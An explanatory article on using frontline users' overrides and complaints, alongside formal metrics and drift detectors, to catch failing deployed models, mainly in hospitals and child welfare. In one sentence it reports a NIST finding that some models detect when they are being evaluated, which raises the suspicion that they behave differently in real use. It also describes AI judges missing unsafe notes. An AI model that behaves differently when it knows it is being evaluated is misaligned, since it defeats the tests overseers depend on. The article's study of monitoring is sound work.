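# Frontline user distrust as an early warning of failure in deployed AI models

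## Deployed models, their frontline users and the signals users give

At Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, an alert kept recommending a beta blocker for heart patients who were already taking one. Clinicians who dismissed it typed replies such as "you are stupid" and "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" into a comment box. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) report in *Cranky comments* that such comments never reached anyone who could fix the alert, and that a student researcher came across them by chance.

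Clinicians like these are frontline users, meaning people who act on a model's outputs in their daily work. Other examples are plant operators, content moderators and programmers. The organisation that puts a model to use is its deployer, whether or not it built the model. Deployers usually judge a model by a formal performance metric, which is a measure of quality computed by a fixed procedure, such as accuracy on cases with known answers or a score on a test set. Frontline users also judge the model when they override it, complain about it or stop relying on it. Because they do this every day, their reactions may reveal that a model has gone wrong before the metrics do. But these reactions may also be uninformative, since people sometimes complain about tools that work well or get used to tools that don't.

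### How a deployed model goes wrong

A model is a procedure that takes data about a case and returns an output, such as a risk score, a warning, a label or a paragraph of text. It is deployed once people act on its output. Some models learn their procedure from past data, while others, including the Boston alert, are rules that somebody wrote by hand. The difference affects what a user can notice. An engineer can check a hand-written rule's specification to see whether a given alert should have appeared, and a single alert that breaks the specification proves a fault. A learned model has an expected error rate even when it works properly, so a user who catches one mistake learns very little about whether the model has got worse.

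Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, that can lower performance. For medical models, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists changes in patients, clinical practice, equipment, disease patterns and data collection among the causes. Comparing this month's cases with last year's can reveal a large enough change in the inputs, but a change in the relation is harder to see. For example, when card thieves learn to imitate ordinary purchases, transactions look the same as before even though the correct answers have changed.

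A system malfunctions when it behaves contrary to its design. The cause may be a broken data feed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, database queries behind a child welfare risk score wrongly returned zeros, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later studied the effects in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Software changes can also cause malfunctions. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One followed an upgrade in which programmers tidied the code for reminders, expecting no change in what the reminders did. The system then fired about 1.24 million alerts where the usual pattern predicted about 381,000, and it suggested mammograms for a healthy two-month-old boy. Similarly, in products built on language models, an edit to the system prompt,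 the standing instructions that a deployer places ahead of every conversation, can alter the behaviour of the whole product.

Other models are unsuited to their setting from the start. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about suicidal patients that uses diagnoses from the patient's problem list instead of the reason for admission, and that gives the nurse no action to take within the alert. Nurses can notice a fault like this on the first day, but a monitor that detects change will miss it because the fault was there from the start.

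### Remarks, overrides and complaints

Informal skepticism takes a user almost no effort. It may be a remark to a colleague, a habit of double-checking, or a private decision to watch the patient instead of the screen. Scientific American describes how Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, worked with a chest sensor that flagged changes in vital signs without giving specifics. She often followed up on its alarms and found nothing, and she also had what she called "my own internal alerts" to go by. No database records reactions like hers, so a deployer learns of them by asking users or overhearing them.

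A user overrides a model by rejecting, changing or ignoring its output. This usually takes a click, and the software can log it automatically. The override rate is the share of outputs shown to users that they override. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes that institutions calculate this rate for each type of task and review those where it is high. The rate can be used to find where experts disagree with the model, but not to determine which of them is right. Industrial plants use a related measure called the service factor, the share of time an automatic controller is switched on.

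A complaint log is any stored record of user reports, including help-desk tickets, free-text comments, appeals and feedback buttons. On content platforms, the appeals log can be used to calculate the overturn rate, which is the share of appealed moderation decisions that the platform reverses. Written complaints take users the most effort, and few users write them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million overridden alerts at two Saudi Arabian hospitals. Users chose no reason for 37.7% of the overrides and typed free text for under 0.5%, and 68% of that text was nonsense such as "CCCC". Roughly one override in a thousand had a readable comment, and most of those comments justified the prescription without criticizing the alert.

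Remarks usually take users the least effort, followed by overrides and then written complaints. Overrides are the easiest to count and remarks the hardest. Complaints fall in between because a computer can count them, but somebody often has to read them to learn what is useful in them. The order of effort can change, since a thumbs-down button makes complaining as easy as overriding, and overriding can take more effort than complaining if it needs a supervisor's approval.

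### Trust and adherence

Trust is an attitude, while adherence, which many researchers call reliance, is the observable act of following an output. An override records that a user did not adhere, but inferring distrust from it is often a mistake. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, describes the link between attitude and behaviour as probabilistic, so a researcher who measures only one can be wrong about the other.

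A user may trust a tool and still override it because other considerations matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues make this point about child welfare call workers, who weigh the risk score alongside staff resources, recent investigations and what the caller said. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 of the 1,243 times it fired, and in 650 of those cases they gave as their reason a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. If they reported their reasons honestly, most of the overrides were not signs of distrust.

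Conversely, a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Beebe, the nurse with the chest sensor, once received an alert that a leukemia patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, she was sure the alert was wrong, but overriding it required a doctor's approval and she could face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the blood, so the alert would count as a success in an override log.

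Heavy use can also hide users' reservations. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day, yet 48% said they trust its output when they can easily verify it, and only 6.6% trust it for important work decisions.

Users can also err by accepting a wrong output (over-reliance) or rejecting a correct one (under-reliance). Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available information shows it is wrong, leads to over-reliance and keeps users from signalling errors the deployer needs to know about. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a model after seeing it err even when it performs better than the alternative, leads to under-reliance and produces overrides of a sound model. Alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing alerts unread after too many unhelpful ones, pushes the override rate so high that a new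 fault can hardly raise it.

### False alarms, missed faults and the base rate

Suppose a deployer checks the override rate every week and treats a marked rise as a signal. A false alarm is a signal in a week when the model is sound. A missed fault is a faulty week with no signal. Suppose also that a rise occurs in 80% of faulty weeks and in 10% of sound ones. Those figures look respectable, but what a signal is worth depends on the base rate as well, meaning the share of weeks in which the model really is faulty. Here are 1,000 weeks under two base rates, with invented numbers:

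| | Model faulty in 20 weeks | Model faulty in 200 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, signal | 16 | 160 |
| Faulty, no signal (missed faults) | 4 | 40 |
| Sound, signal (false alarms) | 98 | 80 |
| Sound, no signal | 882 | 720 |
| Share of signals that are real | 16 of 114 (14%) | 160 of 240 (67%) |

Users react the same way in both columns. With base rate *p*, a signal rate *h* in faulty weeks and a signal rate *f* in sound weeks, the share of signals that are real is *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), and a small *p* lowers this share however alert the users are. Some base rates are high. Of the 120 Boston alert rules with at least ten comments, 75 had a fault or a gap in their logic, so a reviewer choosing among them at random would usually have found something to fix.

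*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how organisations run machine learning systems in practice, notes that repeated alerts that teams can't usefully act on can lead them to ignore their monitors or switch them off. A deployer who investigates every user complaint may waste time on false alarms and start to ignore complaints in the same way.

A quiet week is also evidence that the model is working, since only 4 of the 886 quiet weeks in the left-hand column have a fault. But that figure depends entirely on the assumption that users react to 80% of faulty weeks, and for some faults the true rate is close to zero. Wright and colleagues found that users tended to report wrong alerts, especially a sudden flood of them, and were less likely to report missing ones. One of their cases was a reminder to order thyroid tests for patients on the heart drug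 amiodarone. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed, and the reminder stopped working for patients who started the drug after that date. Doctors had no particular reason to notice that a reminder was missing, and an investigator discovered the fault in February 2013 while demonstrating the system. The researchers estimated that nearly 9,800 reminders had failed to appear.

### Sooner than what

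Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to when a monitor signals it. The question is whether frontline users' reactions have a shorter detection delay than formal metrics. The comparison is meaningful only if their false alarm rates are similar, because a log that receives complaints every day will contain complaints before every fault. The term "formal metrics" also covers several measures that work at very different speeds.

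Outcome data are subject to label delay, the time between a model's output and when its correctness becomes known. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) puts this delay at days or weeks for card fraud and at months or years in clinical settings. It puts the lag for overrides, escalations and complaints at days to weeks. If these figures are about right, user signals should arrive well before outcome data in many clinics but may arrive no sooner in card fraud.

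If faults begin at random times, a quarterly audit that catches every fault will find them six or seven weeks after they begin, on average, so users have plenty of time to notice them first. Often there may be no audit at all. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

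A test suite is a fixed set of cases with known answers that developers run before a release. It can catch the faults it covers before any user sees them. Other faults can reach users, who may not catch them either. At Brigham and Women's, an alert for lead screening in two-year-olds stopped working for 850 days after somebody apparently edited the wrong rule. The hospital's tests at the time would have checked only the rule the engineer meant to edit. Wright and colleagues found the gap in a graph of alert volumes, not in user reports.

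Automatic drift detectors, which need no labels, are the hardest monitors for users to outpace in warning of a failure. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes detectors that compare a model's recent outputs with those of an earlier period and signal when the difference exceeds a threshold. Others compare inputs in the same way. A CUSUM chart, also automatic, keeps a running total of evidence that a rate has changed and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Solozobov describes monitors of inputs and scores as near real time, so users who take days to react will be later than these monitors whenever the inputs visibly shift.

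Users have a better chance of noticing a failure when the inputs look normal and only the right answers have changed. For this kind of failure, Solozobov rates the coverage of input monitors as none and that of overrides and complaints as "moderate", but warns that new policies, seasons and staffing changes also affect override and complaint rates. The ratings are one researcher's judgement. The paper's experiments tested monitors of scores, inputs and model uncertainty, but not overrides or complaints.

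### When a signal exists, when someone reads it, when someone acts

A user's signal can be dated to when the user gives it, when someone responsible for the model reads it, or when someone acts on it. A nurse gives a signal by clicking "override" or typing a comment, but those responsible for the model may read it later or never. A claim that users were early may therefore be true only of the first date. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users often knew about malfunctions that safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of.

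Sometimes the delay comes after users' reports have been read. In another of the Brigham cases, a server reboot left an outside drug classification service returning empty lists, so an alert recommended aspirin or similar drugs for patients who already took them. Users began to report the problem almost immediately, but the teams involved took weeks to find and fix the cause. In the meantime, about 69,600 needless alerts fired.

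Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Of these, 24 had learned of malfunctions from users and 9 had found them through ongoing testing. The sample was small and not representative. The counts also leave out faults that nobody found and do not measure how long the others had run before a user reported them, so user reports could be slow even if they are the most common way faults are discovered.

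Whether a user's signal gets a response depends partly on who is responsible for looking at it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects a single output. In systemic oversight, developers watch the model's behaviour across many cases and retrain or redesign it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report is doing real-time oversight, but no developer is obliged to look at the correction as a result. If the radiologist catches nearly every error, patient outcomes stay good, and a deployer who watches outcomes may keep a failing model in service longer than if the radiologist had caught fewer.

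## Why formal performance metrics can be late

A deployer who monitors a model with a formal performance metric takes a sample of outputs, obtains the correct answers, computes the metric, compares the result with a baseline and raises an alarm if the gap is too large. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, express the last two steps as a formula. The alarm sounds when

*m*(recent cases) < *m*(baseline cases) − *δ*

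where *m* is a metric such as accuracy and *δ* is the largest drop the deployer will tolerate.

The delays at each step add up. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return within 30 days of discharge, and the model develops a fault on 1 March. The hospital won't know the outcome for patients discharged on 31 March until 30 April, so an analyst can't report on March's patients until early May. If the drop in accuracy is too small to tell from chance, the analyst has to wait for April's patients and can't raise the alarm until June. By then, the nurses who use the predictions have had three months to notice the fault.

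### Choosing which outputs to check

Few deployers can check every output, so the faults they can find depend on how they choose a sample. A random sample contains few rare cases. If one patient in a hundred has a certain condition, a random sample of 200 patients will include about two who have it, which is too few to show that the model has started to miss the condition.

A deployer that checks only the cases a model flags never sees the patients the model should have flagged but didn't. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti et al., 2026) therefore recommends that clinicians also review a random sample of unflagged cases.

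### Obtaining the correct answers

Some label delay comes from the prediction task. Nobody can score a model that predicts death within 14 days until the 14 days have passed. The hospital will eventually record whether the patient died, but for other tasks no outcome is ever recorded, and experts have to supply the answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease whose developers validated it against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. Few hospitals could repeat that process every month.

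Generated text is even harder to evaluate because it has no single correct version to compare it with. Clinicians would have to check each AI-written note against the evidence from the visit, and one vendor's software drafts notes for more than a million visits a week. Many developers therefore use AI judges, which are models that grade another model's output against written criteria.

AI judges remove most of the delay, but they miss some important errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that judges across eight designs detected added or altered content well, but were little better than chance at telling an intact note from the same note with a fact removed. In an evaluation of a system that advises on children's care, judges with a pass/fail prompt passed 89–100% of the answers physicians had rated unsafe. A judge's verdicts also depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. In an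 audit of three commercial note-writing tools, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

Experts don't always provide a firm standard either. Three urologists who reviewed an AI auditor's warnings about 124 consultations showed only slight to fair agreement on which warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgement counted as correct.

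### Outcomes that the model changes

Researchers call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcome. If a model warns that a patient will deteriorate and treatment prevents the deterioration, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record.

Treating patients because a model flagged them can make the model look worse than it is, or make it seem to improve while it is getting worse. In an invented example, a model flags 100 patients a month, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent half of the deteriorations, so only 20 appear in the records. Scored on those records, 20% of the model's warnings were right, when the true figure is 40%. Later the model gets worse, and only 30 of the 100 flagged patients would deteriorate without treatment. Staff notice and treat only one flagged patient in three, which prevents about 5 deteriorations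 and leaves 25 in the records. The measured share of correct warnings has risen from 20% to 25% while the true share has fallen from 40% to 30%, because staff lost trust in the model and treated fewer of the patients it flagged.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on performative predictions, describes a remedy in which some patients receive standard care whatever the model predicts, so that their outcomes remain a fair test of its predictions. This is hard to do, partly because a hospital would have to ignore warnings it believes are useful. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a more limited experiment that sets aside a batch of cases to test whether predictions are changing outcomes at all. A deployer can repeat the test at intervals, but each test uses up cases, and the deployer still has to wait for their outcomes.

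### Averages that hide a failing group

A model's overall accuracy can barely change while the model fails one group of patients. If a group makes up 10% of patients and accuracy for that group falls from 90% to 70%, overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 88%. In a random sample of 400 cases, chance commonly moves accuracy by 1.5 points, so an analyst could easily dismiss the drop as noise. But a doctor who mostly treats that group would see about three times as many errors.

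The choice of metric can hide a fault too. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual event rates, so that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the event. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study in which seven models for acute kidney injury continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their calibration worsened. A hospital that tracked only the ranking would have missed this, even though a doctor who treated every patient above a fixed risk might have been treating too many or too few.

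A high rate of agreement with experts can hide the errors that matter most. Abou Mrad and colleagues construct an example with 100 notes, five of them unsafe. One judge passes all five unsafe notes and makes no other mistakes, while another catches all five but wrongly rejects five safe notes. Both agree with clinicians on 95 of the 100 notes.

### Baselines, test sets and yearly audits

Detecting a decline in performance requires a reliable baseline, and deployers often have to build their own. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024. Complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, the shares of sick and healthy people that a device classifies correctly, were disclosed for fewer than a fifth of them. If a hospital measures its own baseline after installation, that baseline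 will include any fault that was there from the start. Comparing each month with the one before can also miss a gradual decline, because a loss of half a point a month is hard to tell from chance, even though it adds up to six points in a year.

A fixed test set avoids some of these problems because the cases stay the same, so a change in the score must come from the model or from randomness in its answers. This is useful when a vendor updates a model without telling its customers. Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart and got a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those changes may have been random, and a different answer isn't always worse, but a result like this is a good reason to investigate.

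A fixed test set can't reveal a change in the conditions of use. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the model will keep the same score on last year's images even if it reads the new ones badly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar point about tests before release, which mostly take place in controlled settings and leave out the variety of real interactions. It adds that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use.

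Finally, the delay depends on how often someone runs the comparison. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) cites a statement in which several international radiology societies prefer continuous monitoring but accept yearly re-evaluation as a minimum. Even a yearly audit that misses nothing will find faults six months late on average, plus any delay in getting labels. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring schedule among the field's open questions.

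### Monitoring without correct answers

Automatic drift detectors avoid label delay because they need no labels. A standard statistical test is enough to compare old and new inputs on a single measurement such as age. But *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* warns that with many measurements at once, such tests need more cases and can miss real changes.

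Deployers can also monitor the distribution of outputs, for example the share of patients a model marks as high-risk or its average confidence. If a model flags 8% of patients every week and then drops to 2%, something has probably changed, but it may be the patients and not the model. A model that makes new mistakes while still flagging 8% will not trigger an alarm.

Input drift does not always reduce a model's performance. If a hospital starts to admit younger patients, the inputs change, but accuracy can stay the same if the signs of disease mean the same thing in younger people and the model was trained on enough of them. Accuracy may even rise if younger patients are easier to diagnose. Performance can also fall without input drift, for example when card thieves imitate ordinary purchases. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* therefore recommends one test for a change in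 the data and another for a loss of performance. The second test usually needs labels, so the deployer may still have to wait for them.

### How D3M works

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, an algorithm meant to tell harmful drift from harmless drift without waiting for labels. It measures disagreement between models. Models that fit the same training data about equally well mostly agree on cases that resemble that data, but they can diverge on unfamiliar cases, where the data did little to settle the answer. Wide disagreement is therefore a sign that the deployed model's answers may be unreliable.

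D3M works in three stages:

1. **Train.** Developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each case instead of a single one. The deployed model uses the average, and D3M can draw alternative predictions from the range without training more models.
2. **Calibrate.** D3M takes a batch of cases that resemble the training data but that the developers held back from training. It draws many alternative sets of predictions for the batch, calculates the share of cases on which each set differs from the deployed model, and stores the highest share. It repeats this with many batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
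3. **Deploy.** D3M collects a batch of new, unlabelled cases of the same size and calculates the highest disagreement in the same way. It raises an alarm if the result falls in the top fraction *α* of the stored values.

With *α* at 10%, as in most of the experiments, about one batch in ten will cause a false alarm when nothing has changed. A deployer who checked one batch a week would get about five false alarms a year.

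Nguyen and colleagues prove guarantees for an idealised version of D3M that searches all the models that fit the training data well, whereas the practical version only samples some of them. The proofs cover yes-or-no predictions. They show that, with enough training data, harmless drift causes false alarms at a rate close to *α* or lower. They also show that D3M detects harmful drift with high probability, given enough cases, if the highest disagreement on the new data exceeds that on the old data. Otherwise, the detection rate stays close to the false alarm rate, however many cases D3M is given. Nguyen and colleagues note that this failure is less likely if the deployed model was accurate to begin with.

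The proofs also assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same, so they don't cover the failures that frontline users have the best chance of noticing first.

The researchers tested D3M on three public datasets in which performance was known to drop: heart disease records from different hospitals, photographs of everyday objects from two collections, and images of lymph node tissue from different hospitals. They compared it with several other methods. One was Detectron, an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data during deployment. Another was a classifier test, which detects input drift by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The table gives average detection rates for batches of 50 cases.

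| | Heart disease | Everyday objects | Lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Classifier test | 98% | 4% | 59% |

With batches of ten cases, D3M detected the drop 89% of the time on lymph nodes, but only 38% on heart disease and 40% on everyday objects. Its detection rate also varied widely between runs. On heart disease with 20 cases, it averaged 25% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points.

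Nguyen and colleagues also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. They trained a model on data from before 2018 and applied it to data from later half-year periods. The patient data changed over time, but the model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few false alarms compared with the other methods. They created harmful drift by training a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then adding patients of other ages. All the methods, including D3M, detected the resulting drop in performance. These results are encouraging, but they come from stored data, and the experiments did not compare D3M with the reactions of frontline users.

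### What hospitals do in practice

Most of these methods are uncommon in hospitals. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, and found a prospective study for surveillance after release in only 62 of them (9%). The share of devices that are monitored could be higher, because a manufacturer may monitor a device without mentioning it in the summary and a hospital may run its own checks. But a hospital that reads the summary before buying will usually not learn how anyone will detect a failure.

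When performance metrics are late, reports to the regulator don't make up for the delay. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and finds that much of the information is missing, vague or inaccurate.

Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists about AI monitoring between April and June 2024, ten in Europe and six in the United States. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI at the time, mainly because many of their projects were still at an early stage of validation. The most common method was to review past cases by hand and compare the AI's results with the radiologists' reports. Only one radiologist described using software to extract diagnoses from the reports. The sample is small, and because the researchers looked for people with experience of or an interest in AI,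 ordinary departments may well do less monitoring.

The obstacle the radiologists mentioned most often was a lack of time and resources. One had done the work unpaid. Several said it was hard to get colleagues to record AI errors consistently, even with an on-screen button for agreeing or disagreeing. One of them pointed out that people tend to click when the AI is wrong and not when it is right, which makes the clicks a poor estimate of the error rate. They also said that some vendors offered no help with monitoring, and that records of patients' ethnicity and other demographic details were often incomplete, which makes it hard to check whether the AI is failing for a particular group.

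The most common audit method compares the AI's result with the radiologist's report. That report is a frontline user's judgement, so the audit counts users' disagreements with the model months after they occur. If a radiologist saw a wrong AI result and followed it, the report will agree with the AI and the audit will count the case as a success. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study of mammogram reading in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. A safer audit would use reports from radiologists who hadn't seen the AI's result.

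If AI reported on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, which UK law currently prohibits, audits of this kind would lose their source of correct answers. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) suggest that radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI calls normal. They don't expect reports of adverse events to be enough, because people rarely report problems with medical devices.

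### What automatic counts catch

Formal monitoring can also find faults that users have almost no chance of seeing. If a model silently stops running, a count of its runs will fall to zero. An automatic check on daily volume might have revealed the broken lead screening alert at Brigham and Women's within days. Such a check needs no labels and, unlike people, works equally well at any hour because it doesn't get tired.

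Normal operational metrics don't show that a model's outputs are right. Rao and colleagues distinguish operational monitoring, which checks that a service is running consistently, from functionality monitoring, which checks that it still works as intended. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* warns that a model's performance can decline while processor and memory use look normal. Many of the 44 studies it reviews propose monitoring systems, but fewer evaluate them in realistic conditions, so it is hard to know how quickly such systems detect faults in practice.

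Formal metrics are also better at detecting small changes. If a model's error rate rises from 5% to 7%, a doctor who sees 20 outputs a week will see an average of 1.4 errors a week instead of 1, and is unlikely to notice. Pooled across users, 10,000 outputs will contain about 700 errors instead of 500, which is far more than chance would explain. But the deployer can only count those errors once it has the correct answers.

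## When users notice a wrong output and when they do not

A deployer can count overrides as soon as users make them, without waiting to learn the correct answers. But overrides are evidence about the model only if users override wrong outputs more often than right ones, and the evidence is stronger when that difference is larger.

### What an override rate measures

Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the chance that a user overrides a wrong output, and *f* the chance that a user overrides a right one. (The same letters had similar roles in the earlier formula for weekly signals, but here they describe single outputs.) The override rate *o* is then

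*o* = *f* + (*h* − *f*)*p*

and a deployer who knows *h* and *f* can work back to the share of wrong outputs:

*p* = (*o* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating Prevalence from the Results of a Screening Test* (1978). In their setting, *h* is the share of sick people who test positive and *f* is the share of healthy people who do.

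Here are some invented examples:

| | Wrong outputs (*p*) | Wrong outputs overridden (*h*) | Right outputs overridden (*f*) | Override rate (*o*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 60% | 20% | 24% |
| The model gets worse | 25% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Users tire of the tool | 10% | 60% | 27% | 30% |
| The model gets worse and users catch fewer errors | 25% | 36% | 20% | 24% |

The override rate rises from 24% to 30% if the model makes two and a half times as many errors. It rises just as much if the model stays the same but tired users override about 27% of correct outputs instead of 20%. If users become less careful while the model gets worse, the override rate may not change.

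Estimates of *p* are also imprecise. If users override 24% of 400 outputs, the override rate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. To estimate *p*, the deployer divides by *h* − *f*, which is 0.4 here, so the margin grows to about 10 points. The model's error rate could be anywhere from zero to 20%. The closer *h* is to *f*, the wider the range, and if they are equal, the override rate does not depend on the error rate.

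To find *h* and *f*, a deployer needs a sample of outputs with known correct answers, which it was trying to avoid waiting for. It can collect that sample once and reuse the values for a while, but only if users' habits stay the same.

### How people adjust to an unreliable machine

Laboratory experiments suggest that users' habits change with the machine's reliability. In *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (Lee and Moray, 1992), participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant whose pumps they could control automatically or by hand. The researchers introduced faults and asked participants to rate their trust in the system. Trust fell when a fault occurred and recovered only gradually, so users' distrust may outlast the fault that caused it.

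In a second experiment, reported in *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation* (1994), Lee and Moray found that people tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual control. Overrides can therefore increase because users have become more confident in their own control, even if the machine hasn't changed.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* that about 90% of participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If three-quarters of the alarms were true, they responded to about three-quarters of all alarms. Most of the other participants responded to nearly all the alarms or nearly none.

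Probability matching is an inefficient way to deal with individual alarms. If 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to a random 75% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while someone who responds to every alarm is right 75% of the time.

Matching can be useful to a deployer, though. People who match at random ignore true and false alarms equally often, so *h* equals *f* and the formula can't recover *p*. But if the share of true alarms drops from 75% to 50%, the share of alarms that people ignore rises from 25% to 50%. A deployer could use that rise to detect that the alarm system had got worse, even if users can't tell which alarms are false.

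User distrust only works as an early warning if users know, or can find out, how often a model's alarms are true. A nurse who checks on a patient after an alarm usually finds out quickly. A child welfare worker who decides against investigating a family may never learn whether the child came to harm.

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence on whether users notice a real fault comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers there decide whether to send a report of possible neglect for investigation, or "screen in" the report. In August 2016, the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that scores each report from 1 to 20. It predicted both the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years and the risk that someone would report the child again. Workers saw the higher of the two scores for the highest-scoring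 child in the report.

If a child's predicted risk of removal was 18 or more, the tool marked the report as a "mandatory" screen-in, but a worker could still screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

The fault that returned zeros for some of the model's inputs made some scores wrong. Most errors were small, and scores were more often too low than too high. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, but they could recalculate each score from correct inputs and compare it with the score the worker saw.

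De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017, after removing reports that workers had no choice about. Workers screened in 66% of all reports that the tool showed as mandatory, but only 57% of those it wrongly showed as mandatory. The difference was much larger when scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest.

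Investigators' later decisions suggest that the workers chose well. Among investigated families in the same score range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers may not have noticed the errors. If a family's true risk was higher than its score, even a worker who never looked at the score would have been more likely to send the report for investigation. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) describes a survey in which three workers who didn't use the tool in their recommendations explained that they had made up their minds before they ran the score.

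The score did have some influence. Before the tool arrived, workers screened in 58% of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory under the corrected scores, and afterwards they screened in 71%. Workers seem to have used the score as one piece of evidence among several, and the other evidence often outweighed it when it was wrong.

A 2022 reanalysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the errors depended partly on the characteristics of the case. Even among reports with the same corrected score, workers were more likely to screen in those whose original score was too low, and the county was more likely to open a case for those families after an investigation. These families were probably riskier in ways that even the corrected score missed, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from workers compensating for wrong scores.

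The reanalysis also included only 41 reports that the tool had wrongly marked as mandatory. With so few, chance could move the screen-in rate by about 15 points either way, so the gap between 66% and 57% is weak evidence that workers resisted the wrong flags. The researchers found hints of automation bias in these cases. There is much stronger evidence that workers avoided errors when the score was too low.

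### Why workers could correct the scores

Workers had information that didn't pass through the model. They heard the call and could look up a family's history in the county's database, where the records were correct even when the model received zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the results. They add that the workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records.

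The tool displayed a score without explaining it or listing its inputs. If it had shown "previous reports: 0" for a family with a long history of reports, a worker might have recognised the fault at once. But De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a summary of the inputs could also have made the fault harder to notice, if workers had trusted it and stopped checking the database.

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether experience without the tool made workers better at correcting it. They compared 11 senior workers who had screened calls before the tool arrived, 16 junior workers who started afterwards, and 49 temporary workers. Junior workers followed the score slightly more closely than senior workers. For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the score raised the chance of a screen-in by about 0.8 percentage points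 for senior workers and 1.1 percentage points for junior workers.

But the groups were about equally good at compensating for scores that were too low. Among reports without a mandatory flag, an underestimated score made a screen-in about 14 percentage points more likely for senior workers, 15 for junior workers and 14 for temporary workers, compared with similar reports that had the same displayed score. The differences between groups are well within what chance would produce. Access to the records therefore looks like a better explanation than experience, although junior workers may have learned their habits from senior colleagues.

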